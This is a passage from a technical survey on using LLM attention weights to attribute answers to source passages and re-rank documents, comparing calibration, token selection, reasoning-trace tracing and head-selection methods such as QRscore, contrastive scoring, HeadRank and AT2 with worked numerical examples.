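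Calibration is also harder to apply to attribution because "N/A" is a natural empty question, but an answer has no obvious empty counterpart. If only the question is replaced, the answer tokens can still attend to their source, so the subtraction could remove part of the evidence along with the background.

### Dropping and re-weighting tokens

After the subtraction, Chen and colleagues drop every token whose calibrated score is more than two standard deviations below the average for its document, then sum the rest. Without the filter, a few punctuation marks could pull down the score of a relevant document.

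But the filter removes only low outliers, which introduces another length bias. If a document's token scores were normally distributed noise around zero, cutting off the low tail would raise their sum by about 0.054 standard deviations per token. That is 2.7 standard deviations for 50 tokens and 27 for 500, which is more than the roughly 22 by which the sum of 500 such scores typically varies by chance. Real scores are not normally distributed, so the size of the effect will differ, but longer irrelevant documents would still gain more from the filter than shorter ones.

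The cutoff also fails when low scores are common. If more than a fifth of a document's tokens share the same low score and the rest are about equal, the low scores are less than two standard deviations below the average, so the cutoff removes none of them. A table with a separator after every second or third word could easily reach that share.

Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, start from the observation that raw attention favors long documents, and add two adjustments to the calibrated scores. The first reduces the weight of words from the question that appear in many of the candidate documents. The second favors documents whose attention is spread over many tokens. The full procedure has five steps:

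1. Calibrate the token scores with "N/A" and drop the low outliers.
2. For each token that also occurs in the question, count the number $d$ of documents that contain it, out of $N$ in total, and multiply its score by $w = \log\frac{N+1}{d+1} \,/\, \log(N+1)$.
3. Add up the token scores of each document to get a base score $B$.
4. Divide each token's score by $B$ to get its share $p_j$ of the document's total, and compute the normalized entropy $E = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j \,/\, \log n$. This is 1 if all $n$ tokens have equal shares and 0 if one token has everything.
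5. Multiply $B$ by $1 + (E - \bar{E})$, where $\bar{E}$ is the average entropy of the documents, weighted by their base scores.

Their main test has 200 candidates, so a question word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 0, one that appears in 20 gets 0.43, and one that appears in a single document gets 0.87. The weighting helps with length indirectly, because a long document can repeat the question's common words many times and receive attention for each repetition. The formula is less suitable for a handful of passages. With five, even a question word found in only one passage loses 39% of its score, while words that are not in the question lose nothing.

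In the entropy step, dividing by $\log n$ stops long documents from getting a higher entropy just for having more tokens. But if five tokens share all the attention equally, $E$ is 0.44 in a 40-token document and 0.30 in a 200-token one, so the longer document gets a lower multiplier for the same evidence. If attention is spread evenly across all tokens, $E$ is 1 at any length. A long document that receives only background attention therefore gets the largest possible boost, which would widen passage A's lead in the earlier example. The formula also requires positive scores, but the subtraction in step 1 can leave small negative ones that the filter keeps.

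This is nearly the opposite of the top-K mean, which uses only a few tokens. Both rules improved on their baselines, but in different tasks. A newspaper article relevant to a search may be relevant throughout, unlike a passage with a planted instruction.

Re-weighting raised nDCG@10 by only 0.4 to 1.1 points, averaged over the 11 datasets, across three models and two ways of choosing heads. Tian and colleagues report that the entropy step helps more on collections with longer documents. With Llama-3.2 3B and all heads, it added 0.4 points on Robust04 and 0.6 on News, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for the question-word step. With 512 questions per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. These results also compare different collections, so they don't show whether the method treats long and short documents in the same list more fairly.

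The question-word step can also do harm. Tian and colleagues note that on SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, it may penalize frequent terms that carry information. But the loss was only 0.1 points, in one of the four combinations of model and heads they tested there. The risk seems greater for attribution. If someone asks when a contract ends, the clause that answers the question probably contains the word "contract", and so do most of the other clauses.

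### Where the passage boundaries fall

Passage lengths depend on where someone cuts the text, so the choice of boundaries can distort a ranking too. The operators react differently when two neighboring passages $P$ and $Q$ become one:

- The sum of the merged passage is the sum of $P$ plus the sum of $Q$.
- Its mean lies between the two means, closer to that of the longer passage.
- Its maximum is the higher of the two maxima.
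- Its top-K mean is at least as high as either one, provided that both passages have K tokens or more.

Under the sum, splitting a passage can drop it from first place. If passage A from the earlier example were split into two passages of 100 tokens, each would score 0.080, just behind B's 0.082, even though the text and attention weights are the same. Under the mean, merging can lower a passage's rank instead, because a decisive sentence is averaged with its neighbors. Splitting a passage always produces at least one part whose mean is at least as high as that of the whole, so finer cuts help passages with uneven attention. The maximum is the most stable of the four, since the top passage is always the one containing the highest-scoring token. All four are identical when every passage is a single token, so the choice of operator matters more as passages get larger.

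When passage scores are sums of token scores, a program can compute the token scores once and use them to show consistent scores for sentences, paragraphs and sections. But this is useful for attribution only if actual contributions add up in the same way.

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) provide evidence that the effect of removing a paragraph often tracks the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and paragraphs from HotpotQA, they measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they removed a whole paragraph. They compared this with the total of the drops from removing each of its sentences separately, and the correlation was 0.97. They use this to save computation by first removing whole paragraphs and then testing individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.

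If removal effects add up, a long passage with three useful sentences should score higher than a short passage with one. Dividing by length would hide that difference. In that case, only the background part of the length effect is a distortion, which is another reason to subtract the background rather than divide by length. A mean is still useful for other purposes, such as showing a reader where the evidence is densest.

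A correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that the sentence effects add up exactly to the paragraph's effect. HotpotQA includes distractor paragraphs that have little effect on the answer, so a few influential paragraphs can account for most of the correlation. The correlation would also be just as high if the sentence total were always half the paragraph's effect. Additivity can fail when two sentences state the same date. Removing either one may change nothing, while removing both eliminates the information needed for the answer. The sentence effects then add up to zero although the paragraph's effect is large. Additivity can also fail when the answer needs both sentences, because removing either one may have the paragraph's full effect, which makes the total twice as large. Attention mass would also need to track removal effects.

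Chunk boundaries affect a method's measured accuracy as well as its scores. *AttnTrace* can score sentences, passages or paragraphs, but its tests on long documents use 100-word chunks and count a chunk as malicious if it overlaps with a planted instruction at all. A 20-word instruction would cross a boundary about 19% of the time and produce two malicious chunks, one of which might contain only its last few words. With five planted instructions and a limit of five reported chunks, there would often be more malicious chunks than the method could report. Even a perfect method would then have an average recall of at most about 0.86.

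A peak-based score could be made additive by taking the maximum within each sentence and summing these maxima. Totals would stay consistent when passages are split or merged at sentence boundaries, and a single decisive token could still contribute a lot. Passages with more sentences would still tend to score higher because they have more maxima to add, though the effect would be milder than with a plain sum. This score would therefore need a background subtraction as well.

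## Which answer or question tokens should the attention be read from?

The token scores in the earlier examples were already averages over the answer tokens. This averaging can also change the passage ranking, because most words in an answer are grammatical or repeat the question, and the attention from words like "was" or "the" gives little information about where a fact came from.

Suppose a 20-token answer states where two companies signed a contract, and only the word "Geneva" comes from the context. Passage A gives general background on the companies, and passage B names the city.

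| Passage | Attention from each of the 19 other tokens | Attention from "Geneva" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.039 |

Passage A ranks first, although passage B supplied the city. The token "Geneva" gives B 0.35 more attention than A, and every other token gives A 0.03 more than B, so B ranks first only if the answer has 12 tokens or fewer. With the same weights, a longer answer would be attributed to the wrong passage.

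A rule can read attention from several places:

| Read from | What the score describes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token | the choice of the answer's first token | that token may be "The" |
| All question tokens | relevance to the question | it is the same for every answer |
| All answer tokens | the answer as a whole | filler can outvote a decisive word |
| One sentence or clause | a single claim | the source may only be clear from other sentences |
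| Selected tokens | the words most likely to depend on the context | it is only as good as the selection |

The first two options use attention computed before the model generates an answer, so two contradictory answers sampled from the same prompt get the same passage scores.

"The attention of an answer token" can refer to either of two positions, because a model predicts each token from the position before it. The attention that went into choosing "Geneva" is therefore found at the preceding token. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, use that earlier position, as do Cohen-Wang and colleagues. *AggTruth* (2025), on detecting answers that the context does not support, instead uses the attention from the next step, when the chosen token is already part of the input. It notes that the earlier attention is the same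 whichever token the model then picks. If "Geneva" from one passage and "Zurich" from another were about equally likely, that attention can't show which passage supplied the chosen token. The later attention can, but it may also reflect the model looking for matching words after the choice was made. The difference matters most for one-word answers, since for a long clause the two methods share all but one position.

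### Attrieval: selecting tokens from the model's reasoning

Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, compared several ways of selecting generated tokens. Their method, Attrieval, uses attention to help a model answer questions about a long text. The model first writes out its reasoning and an answer, and then:

1. Attrieval averages the attention from the generated tokens over all heads in the last quarter of the layers.
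2. It splits the context into statements at punctuation marks. It drops any statement that contains one of the 50 most attended tokens for at least 99% of the generated tokens, because such constant attention probably has little to do with content.
3. It scores the remaining statements by their average attention, adds the top ten to the prompt, and has the model answer again.

A variant reads only from ten selected tokens. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "retriever" tokens, which draw on the context, from "reasoner" tokens, which work with facts already cited. To find the retriever tokens, they compare the model's predictions at each position $t$ with and without the context in the prompt:

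$$D_t = \sum_v P_t^{\text{with}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_t^{\text{with}}(v)}{P_t^{\text{without}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ the model could produce. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 when the context makes no difference to the prediction. The variant keeps the ten answer tokens with the highest values. In effect, it selects these tokens by testing how much the prediction changes when the whole context is removed at once.

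The test of these options used Llama-3.2 3B and synthetic questions that require two linked facts, such as Nancy's age and the difference between her age and Quinn's. Unrelated text surrounds the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers by context length in tokens, with 100 questions per length.

| Attention read from | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No statements added | 55 | 41 | 28 | 14 |
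| All reasoning tokens | 76 | 75 | 63 | 57 |
| First ten tokens | 66 | 56 | 49 | 39 |
| Ten random tokens | 76 | 69 | 62 | 60 |
| Ten tokens with the highest KL | 79 | 80 | 77 | 61 |
| 150 random words instead of the reasoning | 61 | 60 | 55 | 48 |

Ten random tokens do about as well as all of them, as expected, since a random sample should have roughly the same average as the whole. KL selection does better at every length, but with only 100 questions, the 14-point gap at 16K is the only one clearly larger than noise. In other settings, covering three models and three datasets, KL selection beat reading from all tokens in three of the nine combinations, tied in three and lost in three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ten tokens may be too few for Qwen models, which write longer reasoning.

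Surprisingly, the random words in the last row still produce about two thirds of the improvement, even though they have nothing to do with the question or the context. The hidden facts probably attract attention whatever text follows, because each one begins with the same announcement and the prompt includes an instruction to memorize them. Much of Attrieval's success on this test may therefore come from finding conspicuous statements rather than the ones used in the reasoning.

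Attrieval helps because the model often attends to a fact that its reasoning then fails to mention or use. This is useful for a second attempt, but it is a problem for attribution because a statement can score highly without having contributed to the first answer.

The first ten tokens do worse than the random words at three of the four lengths, perhaps because reasoning tends to open with stock phrases. In *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023) found a similarly slow start in long answers from an older type of model that processes each passage separately. They gave it 100 passages per question and measured what share of the most attended tokens came from the passage marked as relevant. In most layers, that share peaked around the 20th generated token and then declined. But in the layer they examined more closely, the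 relevant passage stayed ahead of every other passage throughout. These are averages over 1,000 questions, so the top passage for a single answer could still depend on which token the attention is read from.

### Union or average over a target span

Another way to protect a decisive word is to discard each answer token's weak attention before combining the tokens. Ding and colleagues keep only the two most attended prompt tokens for each token in a chosen span of the answer. They take the union of the document tokens that remain, drop any isolated ones, and add up the scores in each passage. In the Geneva example, the two tokens kept for each filler word would probably be punctuation or the start of the prompt, and A's small lead would disappear.

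A short span can also contain too little information. If the answer is that a company earned one million and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013 respectively, the model writes "one" before it writes "million dollars" or "2012". Ding and colleagues therefore use a dependency parser, which maps the grammatical relations in a sentence as a tree. They find the nearest verb above the target word in the tree and add the words that depend on that verb, except for unrelated parallel items. For "one", they add "company", "earned", "million dollars" and "2012" but not "two million" or "2013".

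They compared union with averaging using the similarity between the model's internal vectors, not attention weights. The task was to find the evidence that people had marked, which was a passage in the QuoteSum dataset and a sentence in VERI-GRAN. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | QuoteSum, Qwen2 | QuoteSum, Llama 2 | VERI-GRAN, Qwen2 | VERI-GRAN, Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, span only | 80.4 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
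| Union, span only | 80.0 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 65.3 |
| Average, with related words | 79.3 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Union, with related words | 89.4 | 88.6 | 81.9 | 80.3 |

With the span alone, union scores highest in three of the four columns, although the paper's text describes it as worse. Adding related words raises union's scores by 8 to 15 points and lowers averaging's scores in every column. Extra words seem useful as long as the method selects evidence for each word separately before combining the results.

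This result only partly applies to attention. The averaging method blends the span's vectors into one before searching for a match, which can lose information. With attention weights, adding and averaging over the span give the same ranking, so the union rule differs from a plain average only in what it discards, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discarding.

The related words do help with attention itself. With Qwen2, they raised accuracy from 79.4% to 93.3% on QuoteSum and from 70.9% to 84.6% on VERI-GRAN. Widening the span to the whole sentence worked less well. In a removal test on QuoteSum with Qwen2, deleting the top-ranked passage lowered the span's log-probability by 6.17 with the related words and 4.08 without them. The largest possible drop from deleting any single passage averaged 6.41. On VERI-GRAN, the drop was 3.48 for attention with related words. Averaging internal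 vectors gave a drop within 0.01 of that, despite agreeing much less with human labels. Both datasets focus on answers that copy the source word for word, so paraphrases could be harder.

Counting the tokens that point to each document can still miss a document that supplies only one decisive word. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), which uses output scores instead of attention, credits a document when enough of a statement's tokens pass a threshold. "Geneva" is only 5% of the example answer, so requiring more than 5% of the tokens to pass would leave B out.

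### One clause at a time

Splitting the answer into clauses limits how much filler can surround a decisive word. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, does this with a single head chosen in advance. It averages the head's attention over each clause's tokens, rescales the result to sum to 1 over the documents, and adds up the share $q_j$ that falls on each source sentence $j$. To decide whether to cite anything, it subtracts the normalized entropy $E$ from the highest share:

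$$\text{confidence} = \max_j q_j - E$$

As in *ReAttn*, $E$ rises toward 1 as the attention spreads out, but here it covers source sentences instead of tokens. The method withholds the citation if the confidence is −0.7 or lower. Otherwise, it cites every sentence with more than half the highest share.

The threshold can be met without any sentence receiving most of the attention. In a document of 500 sentences, one sentence with 19% of the attention is enough for a citation, even if the rest is spread evenly. Ten sentences with 10% each give a confidence of −0.27, so the method cites all ten. A clause that combines many sources can therefore keep its citations.

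On LongBench-Cite, a collection of questions about long documents, the method reached an F1 score of 82.7 with Qwen2.5-7B. F1 combines the precision and recall of the citations, with GPT-4o judging whether the cited text supported each statement. Matching clauses to sources by text similarity scored 65.8. Removing the entropy term lowered the method's score to 78.9, and using averages instead of sums lowered it to 77.4. The paper's explanation for false citations is that they were added to clauses that needed none, but precision rose slightly without the entropy term, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

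These results call for caution because GPT-4o judged whether the attributed text supported the answer, not whether it contributed to it, and no test removed the text to see if the answer changed. The paper's limitations section also discusses merging fine-tuned models, which is unrelated to its subject and raises doubts about how carefully the rest of the paper was checked.

### When the answer attends to the model's own text

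A model can also attend to what it has already written, so it may take a fact from there instead of from the passage. This is especially likely in reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Averaged over all layers and heads, answer tokens attended most to the answer itself, substantially to the reasoning, and relatively little to the question and instructions. The main results are for math problems with short questions, and some heads favored the reasoning simply because it was long. However, the answers did depend on the reasoning, since altering the model's internal activations at key reasoning tokens could change them.

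A passage loses some of its attention share because the reasoning adds tokens to the context. If attention were spread evenly, 5,000 tokens of reasoning after a 10,000-token prompt would cut every passage's share by a third, without changing how the passages rank at a given token.

Counting the attention that reaches a passage through the model's reasoning can change the ranking. Suppose 0.02 of the final answer's attention goes to the relevant passage, 0.03 to an irrelevant passage and 0.50 to a sentence in the reasoning. When the model wrote that sentence, 0.40 of its attention went to the relevant passage and 0.02 to the irrelevant one. Direct attention alone ranks the irrelevant passage first, 0.03 to 0.02. Including the path through the reasoning gives 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.22 for the relevant passage and 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.04 for the irrelevant one.

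*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) extends this calculation to every generated token, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does something similar for models that also process images. *DeltaTrace* (2026) attributes the reasoning and the answer together without relying on attention weights. Multiplying attention weights assumes that each weight measures how much information a token passed on, so errors can build up along the path.

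In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) measured the problem in conversations where an AI agent uses tools and restates their results over many turns. They call it "provenance collapse" because the final message attends to the agent's summary instead of the original source. Their method scores all earlier turns and follows the top three. If the agent wrote one of these turns, the method repeats the scoring with that turn as the target. If the turn is a tool's result, the method goes back to the request that produced the result. Each path ends at a user or system message, or at a fixed maximum depth.

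On TauBench, a set of airline and retail conversations, reading attention once found 18% of the original sources on average, while tracing back found 87%. GPT-4.1 wrote these conversations, so the attention came from a different model. When the same model wrote the text and supplied the attention, a single reading found 27% to 31% and tracing found 89% to 91%, though on fewer claims. Tracing also raised the figure from 40% to 77% when text similarity replaced attention, so much of the improvement comes from following the chain. Language models produced the reference sources, and people checked only some of them.

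Each step back reads attention from the whole turn. If a turn restates six facts, its attention covers the sources of all six, even if the final claim used only one. Reading from the entire reasoning trace has a similar weakness, because a passage that was discussed and ruled out can score as high as the one used for the answer.

A more selective approach would first find the parts of the reasoning that the answer relied on, then read the attention from those parts to the passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the first step as a separate task, with sentences of the reasoning as the sources. *Think Clearly* (2025) looks for important parts of the reasoning using the attention from the token that marks its end.

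*Reading Citations from Attention* rescales attention to sum to 1 over the documents, which can hide how little the answer attended to them. A clause with 2% of its attention on the documents can get the same scores as one with 60%. Reporting the original total alongside the scores would show when the passage ranking is based on only a small share of the attention.

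## Which layers and heads should count, and how are they chosen?

An equal average over heads can hide a few decisive heads, just as an average over answer tokens can hide a decisive word. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads. Ten of them each put half of their attention on the right passage and none on a wrong one. The other 1,014 do unrelated work and each put 0.004 of their attention on the right passage and 0.010 on the wrong one, perhaps because the wrong one is two and a half times as long. The wrong passage then scores higher, averaging 0.0099 against 0.0088.

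More generally, let a share $f$ of the heads favor the right passage by $a$, and let the rest favor the wrong one by $b$. The equal average ranks the right passage first only if

$$f > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.006, so more than 1.2% of the heads, or at least 13 of the 1,024, would have to be informative for the ranking to be correct. Dropping 181 of the uninformative heads would also correct it, so even a crude selection can work if it keeps the informative heads.

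Measurements suggest that informative heads are this rare, although none is as clear-cut as the ten in the example. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They measured how much attention each head gave to that document while the model wrote its response. Of the 672 heads, 2 gave it more than 0.2 of their attention on average, 37 more than 0.1, and 113 more than 0.05. A head that divided all its attention evenly among the 20 documents would give each one 0.05, so most heads did no better than that.

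The strongest head gave 0.209 to the right document and 0.516 to the other 19 together. When the model answered correctly, this head gave 0.290 to the right document and 0.125 to the most attended wrong one. On questions that the model could answer from the right document alone but got wrong with all 20, the figures were 0.106 and 0.202. This is encouraging for attribution because the wrong answers may well have come from the wrong documents, though the study did not trace their source.

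Zhu and colleagues also changed the attention directly. Raising the right document's share of attention in the 20 strongest heads increased accuracy from 59% to as much as 92%, above the 85% the model reached when it saw only that document. Lowering the share could reduce accuracy to 32%, close to the 28% the model reached without the document. Raising the share in up to 20 random heads made almost no difference. In this model, at least, the heads that attend most to the right document also have an unusually large influence on the answer.

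### Choosing whole layers

The simplest way to leave out uninformative heads is to average over only some layers. Attrieval keeps the last quarter, Yan and colleagues keep the last third, and *InfoMem* keeps only the final layer.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all three choices would miss most of the strong heads. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and most of the 37 heads above 0.1 are in layers 8 to 18. The last third begins at about layer 19 and the last quarter at layer 21. Attrieval still improved this model's answers, but replacing the reasoning with random words also helped a lot in that test, so the improvement is weak evidence that the last quarter was a good choice.

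Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, compared the layers one at a time. They used questions that break down into as many as four simpler ones, some of which depend on an earlier answer. For example, to find the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, one first has to find out when the fire happened. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the attention over its $H$ heads and took the highest value from any question token to any token in a paragraph:

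$$s_\ell(P) = \max_{i \in P,\; t \in q}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$$

They then ranked the paragraphs by this score and checked where the right one for each simpler question placed. In Llama-3.2-3B, only certain layers ranked the right paragraphs highly, and most of those layers were in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to do better on the first question, and later layers on the questions that depended on its answer. This makes sense if the model has to find the year of the fire before it can look for the population in that year. In that case, a single layer could miss part of the evidence.

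AttentionRetriever therefore keeps every layer that ranked best for at least one of the simpler questions, up to four layers in total. It takes the maximum over these layers, so a sentence needs to stand out in only one of them. On six collections of questions about single documents, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.547 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.409 for the best existing method tested. But it also uses a text-embedding model and finds further paragraphs through the names they share, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing layers. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the final layer of Qwen-2 locates relevant text accurately, but they doubt it applies to other models.

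Tran and colleagues chose heads by how well they separated right documents from wrong ones, and found that middle layers did best in re-ranking tests. Removing the second half of the layers from Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B left the ranking almost as accurate and cut memory use by about 40% and processing time by about 20%. These savings matter less for attribution, because the model needs all its layers to write the answer.

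These studies differ in model, task and metric, and any of the three could explain why they favor different layers. Two of them, however, used the same model, Llama-3.1 8B. The heads that Tran and colleagues selected are concentrated in the middle layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a coefficient to each head to predict the effects of removing text, and the large coefficients were spread fairly evenly across the layers. The architecture can't explain this difference, but the first study measured relevance from the question tokens and the second measured contribution from the answer tokens, so we would expect them to favor different heads.

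The architecture also matters. With the same fitting method, the large coefficients in Phi-3.5-mini were concentrated in the middle layers, so a fixed rule such as "the last third" is unlikely to suit every model.

Choosing whole layers is also imprecise, because each one contains many uninformative heads. The five strongest heads that Zhu and colleagues found are in layers 12 to 15, but keeping all four layers would dilute those five heads with 91 others.

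### Choosing individual heads

Most methods for choosing heads need only a small set of examples in which the right passage is known. They score every head on these examples, keep the few with the highest scores, and average the attention from only those heads on new inputs. The methods differ mainly in how they score a head.

The original retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues identified, are heads that copy. The test hides a short "needle" sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model a question that it can answer by repeating the needle. A head copies an answer token if its highest attention weight, at the moment the model writes the token, falls on that same token in the needle. If $a$ is the set of answer tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's score is

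$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

A head that copies four of ten answer tokens scores 0.4, but a head that helps the model paraphrase the needle can score 0 because its attention never falls on the word the model is writing.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, drop the copying requirement. Their QRscore is the attention mass that a head's question tokens give to the documents known to be relevant, averaged over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of examples:

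$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(q,\,D^*) \in \mathcal{T}}\; \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{i \in D^*} A^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $D^*$ contains all tokens of its relevant documents. The method needs labels for these documents but no written answers. To choose heads, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval dataset, or 128 search questions from NaturalQuestions. They kept 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 heads in a 70-billion-parameter model.

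They compared four ways of choosing the heads. The search columns give nDCG@10 on the BEIR benchmarks with the documents in random order, and the chat columns give the percentage of relevant messages in LongMemEval that each method found.

| Heads used | Llama-3.1 8B, search | Llama-3.1 8B, chat | Qwen2.5 7B, search | Qwen2.5 7B, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
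| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 heads with the highest QRscore | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

QRscore heads did best in every column. Most of their lead over the copying heads in search comes from the scoring rule rather than the more realistic examples. When Zhang and colleagues computed QRscore on the same needle tests that identify copying heads, Llama scored 46.8, closing 3.4 points of the 4.1-point gap between the two methods.

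The gain over using all heads was much smaller when the documents were in keyword-search order, with the most likely matches first. Llama-3.1 8B then scored 49.7 with the selected heads and 48.5 with all of them. Shuffling the documents lowered the score by 2.2 points with the selected heads and by 5.7 points with all heads. The heads that QRscore leaves out therefore seem to respond more to where a document appears than to what it contains. Including them could raise or lower a passage's attribution score simply because of its place in the prompt.

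Averaging all heads equally can work less well in larger models, which have more heads. On LongMemEval, the ten highest-scoring messages included 85.3% of the relevant ones when the scores averaged all heads in Llama-3.1 8B, but only 58.2% with the 70-billion-parameter version. With only the selected heads, the figures were 91.8% and 88.3%. A plausible explanation is that the extra heads dilute the signal from the useful ones, though the models also differ in other ways.

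QRscore measures attention from the question tokens, so a high-scoring head might find relevant text without affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1 8B by disabling the 32 heads with the highest QRscores, and the model failed almost completely on the needle test. Disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, and only eight heads were in both groups. At least some heads that find relevant text therefore also help the model use it. But this doesn't show that the answer tokens' attention in those heads would rank the sources of an answer correctly.

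### Penalizing attention to wrong documents

QRscore can select a head that gives a lot of attention to the right document and even more to a wrong one. Tran and colleagues use a contrastive score instead, which compares the right document with its competitors. If $s_h(d)$ is the attention mass that head $h$ gives to document $d$, $d^+$ is the right document and $D^-$ is the set of wrong ones, the score is

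$$\text{contrastive score}(h) = \frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d \in D^-} e^{s_h(d)/\tau}}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 questions from NaturalQuestions and kept eight heads. Each question came with one right document and 49 wrong ones that a search model had scored as similar to the question.

The temperature $\tau$ determines which attention patterns score highly. Suppose head X gives 0.30 of attention to the right document and 0.31 to one of the 49 wrong ones, while head Y gives the same two documents 0.20 and 0.02. Neither head attends to the other 48 documents.

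| Score | Head X | Head Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QRscore | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive, τ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Contrastive, τ = 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the score is close to the share of questions on which the head ranks the right document first. At 0.1, head X still gets the better score, even though it ranks a wrong document first, because the 48 ignored documents each add 1 to the denominator and offset much of the penalty for the one that X attends to. Tran and colleagues used 0.001 for Mistral and Granite but 0.1 for Llama and Qwen, so the penalty for the latter two was weaker than the method's rationale suggests. They report that performance was stable over a broad range of temperatures.

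Averaged over 15 search datasets, with 40 documents per question, the contrastive heads beat the full set on all four models:

| Heads used | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Granite 3.2 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads | 47.9 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Eight heads by QRscore | 48.9 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| Eight contrastive heads | 50.9 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 51.0 |

The documents' original order scored 49.1, so re-ranking with all heads made the results worse on Mistral and left them almost unchanged on Qwen and Granite. The contrastive heads improved on the original order by 1.8 to 3.3 points. They also reduced the bias toward long documents in the length-imbalance test.

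A single dataset, Quora, accounts for about a third of the contrastive heads' average lead over QRscore heads with Qwen, and for nearly two thirds with Llama. The task in Quora is to find a question that means the same as another, and many of the wrong candidates are near-duplicates. With Qwen, QRscore heads scored 61.0 on this task, all heads 71.3 and contrastive heads 81.2. None of the three choices of heads matched the original order, which scored 86.7.

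Comparing right and wrong documents does not always select good heads. Tran and colleagues also scored each head by dividing its attention to the right document by its attention to the wrong ones. On Mistral, this ratio worked nearly as well as the contrastive score, but it reduced Qwen's average to 18.0. A head that hardly attends to any document can have a very large ratio because the denominator is close to zero.

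### HeadRank and the effect of fine-tuning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadRank*, multiply the contrastive score by a second factor that favors concentrated attention:

$$\text{HeadRank score}(h) = \text{contrastive score}(h)\,\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{E_h}{\log L}\right)$$

$E_h$ is the entropy of the head's attention over the whole prompt of $L$ tokens, averaged over the question tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A head that always attends to the first token of the prompt has an entropy of 0 but is not useful, so the contrastive score has to exclude such heads.

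The method keeps eight heads and then fine-tunes the model so that these heads give more attention to better documents. It uses 211 search questions for both steps. Wang and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on three sizes of Qwen3, using the average nDCG@10 over 11 datasets:

| Heads used | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads | 39.2 | 41.4 | 40.1 |
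| Copying heads | 38.8 | 40.5 | 38.5 |
| Heads by QRscore | 40.5 | 41.9 | 44.7 |
| Contrastive heads | 41.1 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| HeadRank, with fine-tuning | 44.6 | 46.1 | 46.7 |

Copying heads do worse than the full set at every size, although they did better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. QRscore is slightly ahead of the contrastive score at 4B, whereas Tran and colleagues found it almost four points behind on a model of the same size and family. The studies used different datasets and numbers of documents, so the ranking of the selection methods seems less certain than it would from any one of these tables.

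HeadRank's advantage of 4.7 to 6.7 points over using all heads also includes the effect of fine-tuning. On financial questions, the fine-tuned 0.6B model scored 26.0 with the eight selected heads and 9.0 with all heads. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that attention across all heads is full of noise. But the model scored 22.7 with all heads before fine-tuning, so most of the gap must come from the training.

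Fine-tuning is a more basic problem for attribution because it changes the attention weights. Explaining an answer requires the attention weights of the model that wrote it, and a version trained to rank documents may use the context differently. The selection score could still be used without fine-tuning, but the published results don't show how well that works.

### AT2: one fitted coefficient per head

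AT2 keeps every head and learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each, which replaces the head weight $w_{\ell h}$ in the general pooling formula. A passage's score is still a weighted sum of the attention mass that each head gives it. AT2 uses attention from the answer tokens and learns the coefficients from the effects of removing text instead of from relevance labels.

Fitting the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ takes four steps:

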